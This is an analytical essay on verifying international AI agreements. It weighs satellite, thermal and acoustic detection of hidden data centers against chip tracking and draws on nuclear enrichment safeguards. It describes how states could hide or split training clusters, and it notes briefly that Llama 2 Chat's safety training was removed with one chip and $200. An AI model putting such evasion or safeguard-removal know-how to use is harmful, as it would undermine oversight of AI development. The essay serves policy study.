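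Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to determine from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images cannot show the chips but considers satellite imagery valuable for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Both case studies support this narrower claim. In each, the analyst already knew where to look and had a company statement or public record to compare with the image.

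### Searching without a lead

A search for undeclared data centers would have to work without that help. According to the study from the Federation of American Scientists, satellite images are probably not well suited to it, because even a very large data hall can look like any other industrial building. Price is another obstacle. At $15 per square kilometer, the low end of the study's range for commercial images, photographing a million square kilometers once would cost $15 million.

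Software could do some of the searching. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, released a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the available sample, a capacity sufficient for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four smaller sites, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts and included a small university cluster.

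The result is encouraging for large sites, but it is weak evidence for a precise size cutoff. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the program tested. If there were 20, a program that finds 86% of such sites would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding them all. Four misses are also too few to show that the program always fails on small sites. The largest site it missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the point at which it starts to fail could be well below 10 megawatts, though detection clearly becomes harder as sites shrink.

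False alarms matter as much as misses when the search covers a whole country or the world. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. If a program searched a million other large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false leads, about as many as there are real data centers to find.

A search would also turn up many data centers that aren't used for AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) say satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

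Thermal images could at least show whether a building is in use. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because heat is hard to mask, and Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature changes little over the day. Public evidence is scarce so far. SatVu (2025), which launched HotSat-1, published a thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. The company says the image shows activity in the cooling systems and substations. SatVu already knew where the data center was, and the data center's operator mines bitcoin.

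### Sites that someone wants to hide

Most of these tests involve companies that were not hiding. Khazna and xAI publicized their projects, and Epoch finds many sites through announcements. A government breaking an agreement would avoid publicity and might try to disguise the building or its equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even 100,000, although they think the larger one would be hard to conceal.

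Intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public researchers can, because they have better satellites, intercepted communications and informants. They do not publish their success rates, and Reeves's work on the Urals grid was also secret, so public research may be a poor guide to what agencies can do now.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail whether a state could secretly train a leading AI model under the sea on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about 150 megawatts. Underwater data centers already exist on a small scale. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kilowatts, and a Chinese company operates commercial underwater data centers off Hainan.

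Once an underwater data center was running, the sea would hide most signs of it. Satellite cameras cannot photograph equipment at the depths current projects use, and in most coastal waters the heat would spread out until the warming was smaller than natural changes in surface temperature. Underwater microphones might pick up the electrical equipment, but they would have to be fairly close. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make similar sounds, so analysts would need a closer survey to confirm the source.

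Building the site would be much easier to notice. Teague and colleagues estimate that about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables an underwater data center needs. Satellites can track these ships even if the crews switch off their location transmitters. The pressure-resistant hulls would probably come from a few known shipyards, which satellites can also watch. These methods work only if someone is watching at the time, and cable-laying before an agreement took effect might look like ordinary commercial work.

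Repairs would create more chances for detection. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Not all would require a technician, but common repairs include reseating connectors and cleaning optical parts by hand. The operators would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending ships to the site.

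Teague and colleagues think a wealthy state could hide a data center underwater but would be more likely to hide one on land, where construction attracts less attention and technicians can reach the machines. An underwater site might be harder to find once it was running, so the best time to look for it is while ships and shipyards are still working on it.

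## If AI hardware shrinks: the centrifuge experience applied to compute

Outsiders can find large AI data centers mainly because the chips need so much electricity and cooling. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training to uranium enrichment and describes a 960-megawatt Amazon campus, beside a nuclear power station, as "detectable and monitorable". The Urals diffusion plant used about 1,000 megawatts and was just as conspicuous, until centrifuges did the same work with about one-fiftieth of the power. Applying the same reduction in power to AI chips shows which monitoring methods would fail and which would still work.

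### A fiftyfold saving in power

Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s require 150 megawatts, of which the chips themselves use about 70 and the servers and network use most of the rest. A fiftyfold saving would reduce the total to 3 megawatts, and a twentyfold saving, closer to what early Soviet centrifuges achieved, would reduce it to 7.5. Both figures are below the roughly 10 megawatts at which an open satellite search has worked.

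The table repeats the calculation for the site with the most computing capacity, Colossus 2, and the one with the most power, New Carlisle. Their power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and leave out cooling. The last column assumes that efficiency improves by 40% a year.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power now | 20-fold saving | 50-fold saving | Time to reach 10 MW |
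|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example cluster | 100,000 | 150 MW | 7.5 MW | 3 MW | 8 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 47 MW | 19 MW | 13.5 years |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 52 MW | 21 MW | 14 years |

The two largest sites would still use about 20 megawatts each, so a satellite search might find them. But a government breaking an agreement might not need that much computing. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents. After a fiftyfold cut in power use, a cluster with that much computing capacity could use too little electricity for a public search to find it.

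Lower power use would also make the building less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten put the floor area of a 10-megawatt data center at about 2,000 square meters, or 5,000 watts per square meter, half as much as a diffusion plant. If the data center used one-fiftieth of the power on the same floor area, it would use 100 watts per square meter, less than a centrifuge plant's 160. But at that density, 100,000 H100-equivalents would still fill about 20,000 square meters, or nearly three soccer fields, unless the equipment also became smaller.

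The comparison with diffusion is weaker for minimum size. A diffusion plant needed thousands of stages to make even a little HEU, whereas anyone can run a handful of AI chips. Data centers are large because their owners want a lot of computing, so they already resemble centrifuge plants in this respect. Small sites are possible today, and more efficient chips would let them do more.

### How fast efficiency is improving

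Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. At that rate, a fiftyfold gain would take almost 12 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, cites a faster rate of about 60% a year. A fiftyfold gain would then take a little over eight years, and the example cluster's power draw would fall to 10 megawatts in under six.

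These estimates assume that the whole site's efficiency improves as fast as its chips' does. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes only about 40% of an AI data center's power use to its GPUs, the main type of AI chip. If the chips in the example cluster became 50 times as efficient and nothing else changed, the site would still use about 81 megawatts, or somewhat less if it also needed less cooling. The centrifuge replaced a diffusion plant's compressors as well as its barriers, so a comparable change in computing would have to include memory, networks and other server equipment.

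As chips have become more efficient, companies have so far built more computing capacity rather than smaller sites. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A government trying to hide a cluster of fixed size would instead use the efficiency gains to make the site smaller.

A sudden fiftyfold saving would probably require a different kind of machine. Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance but must stay extremely cold, photonic chips calculate with light, and analog chips represent numbers as continuous quantities, such as voltages. No such system is publicly known to have trained a model at anything near the scale of 100,000 H100s, so there is no measurement of what one would save at that scale. A manufacturer's efficiency figure for a single chip or operation can't replace that measurement, because it may leave out memory, networking,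 refrigeration or the conversion of signals to and from digital form.

### Three tasks for an AI agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which controls would fail first if a smaller amount of computing became enough to violate an international agreement. They start from the principle that authorities must control every set of chips large enough to violate it, and divide the work into three tasks:

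- *Preventing escape* means making sure that monitored data centers do nothing the agreement forbids.
- *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition* means making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centers.
- *Detecting hidden capacity* means finding existing chips that are outside the system.

The eight proposals reviewed pay most attention to preventing escape, and they set very different limits. One would monitor any cluster with the computing power of 16 H100s or more. Another would require a license above 10¹⁷ operations per second (roughly 100 H100s) and prohibit clusters above 10¹⁹ (roughly 10,000 H100s). A third would set both limits ten times higher, at roughly 1,000 and 100,000 H100s. Several of these limits are below the size at which outsiders can reliably find a site.

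The next table shows a data center as it shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so their figures are lower than Teague's.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large load and cooling system, difficult to hide even deliberately |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building |
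| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Cooling equipment makes the biggest difference between sites with 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter data center looks unusual. A site with 100 H100-equivalents needs only a packaged air conditioner of the kind that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

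The cooling a site needs depends on how much heat it produces, not on how many chips it has. If its power use fell fiftyfold, the example cluster would produce about 3 megawatts of heat, so it could use cooling equipment typical of a much smaller site today. If it still occupied 20,000 square meters, even a cooling tower would not stand out, because many buildings of that size have one.

Other ways of searching have similar limits. Electricity records can reveal a steady load, but a 100-kilowatt load would not stand out among millions of commercial customers, and an operator could generate its own power. Most of the network traffic from training stays inside the building. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions, much like Habib's proposal for detecting centrifuge motors, have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country.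 Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might reveal them.

### Why chip tracking could last longer

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity would fail first, because it gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The other two tasks depend less on size because they start with chips that authorities already know about.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Authorities could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and stop production at any factory they could not track. If a violation needed fewer chips, stealing them in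 transit would become more useful, but tracking would not stop working at any particular cluster size.

Controls on chip factories would eventually weaken if much simpler chips became good enough, because a state might then build a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the data centers using its chips. Inside monitored data centers, inspectors could still check individual chips and, as a last resort, cut off the power. But costs would rise as more companies and governments became able to break the agreement.

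If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, authorities would need to search only for chips made before the agreement. But about a million of those might remain untraced, enough for 200 clusters of 5,000 chips each.

Their comparison is somewhat unfair to detection, because they judge search methods by what they can do today but assume that governments have fully implemented the other controls. They acknowledge that they did not analyze legal and commercial obstacles, disputes over sovereignty, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Such problems can defeat a system that works technically. The IAEA lost count of Iran's centrifuges because Iran withdrew access to its workshops, not because the machines became harder to count.

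The authors also note that the 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis and doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find. They consider the effect of deliberate concealment very uncertain and do not say how to respond once someone finds a violation. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors.

### The case for following chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view earlier. They recommend monitoring both chips and data centers but expect chip tracking to be more reliable, for three reasons.

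Small clusters are hard to find. A data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could hide one. Twenty such sites would hold as many chips as the example cluster, which matters if operators can train one model across several sites. Existing sources could supply the power. They count at least 100 American naval reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

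Chips are also closer than data centers are to what an agreement would regulate. By a 2024 estimate, more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, so inspecting every medium-sized data center would waste effort. It could also expose classified government networks.

Their third reason is the small number of factories, which they put at fewer than 20. But the companies and governments that matter for tracking can change. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's own Ascend chips and has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. A tracking system that covered only American chip designers would miss this cluster, which is almost as large as the one in the example.

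Once chips leave the factory, inspectors could count them and install cameras to check that they stay where their owners say they are. They could do this with today's chips if governments let them in. A less intrusive method would have each chip send signed replies to servers in known locations. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second would show that the chip was no more than 150 kilometers from the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could send the reply from a device elsewhere, so this method requires chips that resist tampering.

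### Checking what chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, adapts an IAEA framework to AI. Inspectors would have to confirm that operators describe their computing accurately, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no large hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could help with all four checks if fully developed.

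| Layer | What it would do | Would it work with existing chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Restrict chips to approved system software and sign records of their work | Only if the features are secure enough |
| Network taps | Record samples of data passing between chips and compare them with declared work | Partly; the strongest versions need redesigned equipment beside the chips |
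| Analog sensors | Measure power use and other physical signs to look for undeclared work | Yes, with new sensors and analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Help staff report violations | Yes |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Yes |
| National intelligence | Look for violations through informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Yes |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because a determined government could evade them.

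Security features inside chips could give inspectors the most detailed view, but they are the hardest to fix if they fail. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in commercial products. Separate taps and sensors partly avoid this problem, but installing one for every chip could require millions of devices, and a small violation could go undetected within their margins of error.

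Power readings alone could not prove that an operator had told the truth. To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of it on computers both sides trust and compare the results. They could then use the sensors to judge whether the declared work accounted for all the activity in the data center. Researchers still need to develop ways to catch operators who invent plausible records of work they never did.

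Another proposal resembles the Iran deal's ban on reconnecting cascades. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology.

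### Nuclear methods and their AI counterparts

| Nuclear method | Closest AI counterpart | Dependence on today's chip designs |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on centrifuge parts | Export controls and chip tracking | High: both rely on a definition of AI chips and a small group of suppliers |
| Inspection of declared plants | Checks inside declared data centers | Varies: high for features built into chips, low for counting and cameras |
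| Environmental sampling | None so far | Not applicable |
| Informants and other human sources | Whistleblower protection, interviews and intelligence | Low |

#### Parts controls

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model for controlling AI chips. American export controls define restricted chips largely by performance. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these controls cannot by themselves show how a buyer uses the chips or reveal diversion through third countries. The Khan network exploited a similar weakness by working through Malaysia and Dubai. Tracking each chip would address the diversion that export licensing alone does not.

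A more efficient version of today's chips would probably remain under these controls, because performance and performance density are among the criteria, but a chip with a different design might not. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) warns that controls based on computing thresholds could miss neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of the brain. For a similar reason, separate entries for laser and electromagnetic enrichment had to be added to the nuclear lists.

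*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that any technical definition will be imperfect but that the American one is a workable starting point. It argues that governments can concentrate on data centers because pooling large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Scher and Thiergart are less certain and warn that pooled gaming chips would cause major problems for verification, though they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a large attempt at pooling.

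#### Inspection of declared sites

Smaller or more efficient hardware need not make declared data centers harder to inspect. IAEA instruments could measure enrichment in a centrifuge plant's pipes even though the plant used little power. Similarly, a network tap or a sensor attached to a server can work even if the building is not visible from space. But inspectors would have to recalibrate their power estimates for each new type of chip, and a new network design could require new taps.

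#### Environmental sampling

None of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed includes an equivalent of environmental sampling. Training a model leaves no lasting residue like the uranium particles found at Kalaye Electric. Saved copies of the model and logs of the work can help inspectors reconstruct what happened, but an operator can delete or falsify them. Sensors for heat, sound or vibration detect only current activity.

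Chips that signed a permanent record of their work could provide some of this missing evidence. But the recording would have to be set up before the violation, whereas nuclear inspectors could find particles in buildings where nobody had planned any monitoring.

#### Human sources

Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new chips, so governments could start them sooner than most technical checks. They would also make those checks harder to evade, since tampering with chips or building a hidden site usually requires several people. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, which would give staff a chance to report violations even if their government tried to stop them.

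Large AI projects currently involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, although the companies define contributors differently. A secret project could use a smaller, vetted group, and automation could reduce the number of engineers it needs. If hidden projects needed fewer people, human sources would become a less reliable way to detect them, even if the chips stayed the same.

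## Where the precedent breaks down for AI compute

The example of a fiftyfold saving in power assumed that a government would still need 100,000 H100-equivalents. A fixed requirement is a safe assumption in enrichment, because producing a significant quantity of HEU takes about 5,000 SWU whatever the machine, just as it did in 1945. But the computing needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability is falling quickly and has no known floor. Other differences also matter, and some make detection easier.

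### Falling compute requirements

Developers keep finding training methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put it at roughly two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

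The spread partly reflects the difficulty of measuring ability. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps scores between 0 and 100%. The authors acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. For example, some models do better than the equation predicts on coding tests and worse on tests that use images.

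The table shows how soon a training run that now needs 100,000 H100-equivalents could be done on a smaller cluster in the same number of days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

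Outside searches become unreliable for projects using fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If only chips improved, by 40% a year, the power needed for the same training run would take almost seven years to fall tenfold. Better training methods could hide a project sooner than better hardware, and the two effects multiply. By analogy, if the separative work needed for a bomb fell threefold a year, it would drop from 5,000 SWU to about 7 SWU in six years, which two Pakistani P-2 centrifuges could supply in a year.

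Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments would have to keep lowering any compute threshold and monitor progressively smaller clusters. Controls on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

Small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. The evidence is partly extrapolated, but if it is right, part of the measured improvement came from using more computing power and would not help someone with only a little.

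Governments could also restrict the research itself. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, since few people can advance the leading models, but expects this to be much less effective once AI systems can do the research. The 1960 secrecy agreement on centrifuges was a similar attempt, and Union Carbide's estimates implied that secrecy would delay a highly industrial country by about three years.

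### How far behind a hidden cluster would be

A small centrifuge plant can make the same weapon-grade uranium as a large one, only more slowly. A small computing cluster may produce only a model that the leading companies surpassed a year or two earlier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with two effects of cheaper training:

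- The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The *performance effect* is that anyone with a fixed budget can train a better model than before. The biggest spenders benefit too, so they usually reach new capabilities first and can keep their lead as older capabilities spread.

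Suppose a hidden cluster has a tenth of the leader's computing capacity, and the leader increases its training compute fivefold a year, the recent rate given in the International AI Safety Report. Suppose also that better methods reduce the compute both need threefold a year. The hidden cluster starts about ten months behind. If it cannot grow without attracting attention, it will be two years behind after two years.

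But this reassurance depends on the leader continuing to advance. If an agreement froze the largest training runs, developers who kept improving their methods on a hidden cluster could match the frozen models in about two years. The performance effect therefore offers the least protection under the strictest agreements, where a single violation would matter most.

A lag also matters less if the danger comes from reaching a certain level of ability rather than from being ahead. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed less than a hundredth of the computing that GPT-4 did. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set the reporting threshold for models trained on biological data at a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

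Pilz and colleagues add that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so further computing added little and smaller developers could catch up. Leading developers might use their stronger models for defense, but some dangers favor the attacker. For example, a developer with a very good protein model might still not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

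The analysis assumes that each developer's spending stays constant and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. The gap would widen if the leading developers spent more, and a leaked or published model could close it almost immediately.

### A product that can be copied

Every additional bomb needs more HEU and another 5,000 SWU or so of enrichment, whereas an AI model needs to be trained only once. The weights (the numbers a model learns during training) of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and fit on a portable drive. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run the finished model.

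Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and remove it from a country, much as the United States removed Libya's centrifuge equipment in 2004. They can also lose track of it, as they did in Iran, but the missing amount cannot grow without more enrichment. But Barnett argues that a government that had deleted every copy of an AI model might be unable to prove it.

Sastry and colleagues see no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Published information about bomb designs has often not been enough to build a bomb, because a state still needs the fissile material. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can skip training it, which is the most expensive step. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, one of Meta's open models, with one chip and $200.

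Training also leaves no residue for inspectors to sample. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more broadly that AI capabilities have no equivalent to the measurable physical quantities IAEA inspectors work with. Uranium enriched to 90% is weapon-grade wherever an inspector finds it, but the number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

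Nuclear inspectors have faced ambiguous objects too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so negotiators had to devise a way to tell them apart. The paper notes that methods for examining the inside of an AI model are not yet good enough to give evidence that experts would generally accept.

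Late discovery is much less useful for AI than for enrichment because a trained model can be copied. Governments learned of Natanz before it had enriched any uranium, but finding it a few years later would still have let them limit further production. Finding a data center the day after it finished training a dangerous model might achieve little, because the operator could already have sent copies elsewhere. Large clusters would still matter for running many copies at once, so controlling them could limit how widely someone used a stolen or hidden model.

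### Fewer producers

Chip production is far more concentrated than the supply of centrifuge parts was. Sastry and colleagues report that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Pakistan could turn to another supplier when one refused, but a government that wants large numbers of the best AI chips has very few alternative suppliers. Purchase records should therefore be better evidence for AI than they were for centrifuges.

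Chips aren't radioactive, so border officials can't detect them as they might detect nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues count this as a disadvantage, but they also compare a chip to a centrifuge and the data it processes to uranium. Centrifuge parts aren't radioactive either, and intelligence services found the parts shipped on the *BBC China* by following the Khan network. Chips are therefore roughly as hard to track as centrifuges.

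AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the concentration as temporary. It cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls encourage targeted countries to build separate supply chains. Kemp similarly argued that a state denied foreign centrifuge parts may learn to do without them.

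How long the advantage lasts depends on how hard the factories are to copy. Most of the centrifuge programs Kemp studied produced a basic machine in about two years with a small team. Barnett says new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature, and thinks a method that needs no giant factory is unlikely to arrive soon. A government could use a larger number of weaker chips instead, but it would need more power and space, which would make the site easier to find.

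### Civil use and sudden changes of workload

Inspectors can track reactor fuel without learning anything about the people who use the electricity. In a data center, customers' work runs on the chips under inspection, so checking what the chips do could expose private data and trade secrets.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use that AI lacks. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. But the same AI model that helps chemists design a drug could help someone make a nerve agent.

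Enrichment plants already blur that line, but AI has many more legitimate uses and far more customers.

A data center can also change its task faster. Glaser's simulated cascade needed one to two days to settle after a change of feed, while an operator can load a new program onto idle chips within minutes. The training itself still takes time, which can be calculated in much the same way as breakout time:

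training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

It would take 100,000 H100s about 39 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the general reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. This estimate uses the H100 peak speed given by Sastry and colleagues, 990 trillion operations a second, and their assumption that training achieves 30% of it. A 5,000-SWU plant needs a similar time, 32 days, to make a bomb's worth of HEU from 20% uranium. A site with Colossus 2's capacity would need three and a half days for the 10²⁶-operation run. Fine-tuning an existing model could be much quicker, just as starting from 60% uranium shortens a breakout.

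Monthly inspections would therefore be too slow for the largest sites. The best solution is to monitor those sites continuously, as the IAEA already does at some nuclear facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the agency's more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals as a precedent. The draft also suggests restricting the numerical precision at which chips calculate, to help distinguish AI from other work.

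### Training at several sites

Even a project that needs 100,000 chips may not need them in one building. In a common training method, groups of chips train separate copies of a model on different data and regularly combine the results. The copies used to need very fast connections, which favored a single large site.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that newer methods can reduce this communication by as much as 500 times, so that ordinary internet connections might be enough. They distinguish two arrangements:

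- *Distributed training* uses several distant sites under one organization's control. OpenAI used it for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, although neither published the distances between sites.
- *Decentralized training* pools computers from many contributors with no central coordinator. By mid-2025 startups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters over the internet, but these performed worse than similar-sized models trained conventionally, and no system was yet fully decentralized.

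Distributed training is the greater concern when searching for government projects, because a government could divide its chips among sites that each look unremarkable. A company could also split a run among cloud providers so that none of them saw enough computing to report. INTELLECT-1, one of the models trained over the internet, combined its copies only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think operators could lengthen the interval to disguise the pattern.

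A state that divided the stages of enrichment among several small centrifuge plants would have to move uranium between them, but data centers can exchange results over cables that already carry other traffic.

Splitting a project does not reduce the total number of chips it needs, so it does little to defeat chip tracking. It also gives searchers more chances to find a site. If 100,000 chips were divided among 100 sites, and each site independently had a 1% chance of discovery, searchers would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The traffic between sites might then lead them to the others. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though a skilled operator might evade the providers.

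### Inspection without a treaty

IAEA inspectors have a legal right to enter declared enrichment plants because nearly every state has joined the NPT. No treaty gives inspectors a comparable right to enter data centers. A government could refuse entry without breaking any agreement, so its refusal would be weaker evidence of wrongdoing than North Korea's was in 1993.

The NPT also offered non-nuclear states something in return for forgoing nuclear weapons, a bargain that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses as a model for AI. A similar offer would be less attractive while, as Klyman and Piliero note, anyone can download many models only one generation behind the best. Companies would also have to cooperate, because they do most of the AI development. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments.

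Nuclear inspection began without strong legal powers too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the first IAEA safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and that governments would once have considered surprise inspections an unacceptable violation of sovereignty. Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly. A treaty would still need consent, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, because the IAEA cannot enforce its own demands.

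The harder problem is that compute requirements may fall faster than countries can negotiate. The IAEA and its members took four years to turn the lessons of Iraq into the Additional Protocol. If the compute needed for an equivalent training run fell by two-thirds each year, it would be 1/81 of the original amount after four years. A treaty with a fixed threshold could be out of date before it took effect, so regulators would need authority to change the threshold without negotiating a new treaty.

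### Defenders and critics of the comparison

Sastry and colleagues compare uranium with AI chips in an appendix. Enrichment turns mined and processed uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material, much as developers use chips from factories to train harmless or dangerous models. Both processes are expensive and difficult, and both depend on physical inputs that authorities can track. They call the comparison imperfect but find the nuclear record encouraging, since inspections, export controls and accounting have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low.

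Baker defends the comparison more narrowly. He considers only large training runs on specialized chips and assumes that researchers develop secure, affordable ways to check them without revealing secrets. He argues that the main obstacles would then resemble ones that governments overcame in nuclear arms control. He reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although weaker ones missed secret plants.

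That record would not include undetected violations, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Governments also choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol, and those with something to hide have more reason to refuse. Baker's case is stronger for declared data centers, where inspectors would have access, than for hidden ones.

An AI Frontiers article rejects the nuclear framework because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, its inputs are harder to control, and its strategic value rises gradually, while even an old, simple bomb transforms a country's position. The article recommends relying on standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

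Its argument about inputs exaggerates how easy uranium was to control. It says nuclear technology depends on scarce, geographically concentrated materials, but Baker describes uranium sources and processing facilities as relatively dispersed and the chip supply chain as highly concentrated. Kemp's history of centrifuges also shows that many countries could enrich uranium on their own. Its point about strategic value is stronger because it supports the idea that a small hidden cluster may matter less than a small hidden enrichment plant.

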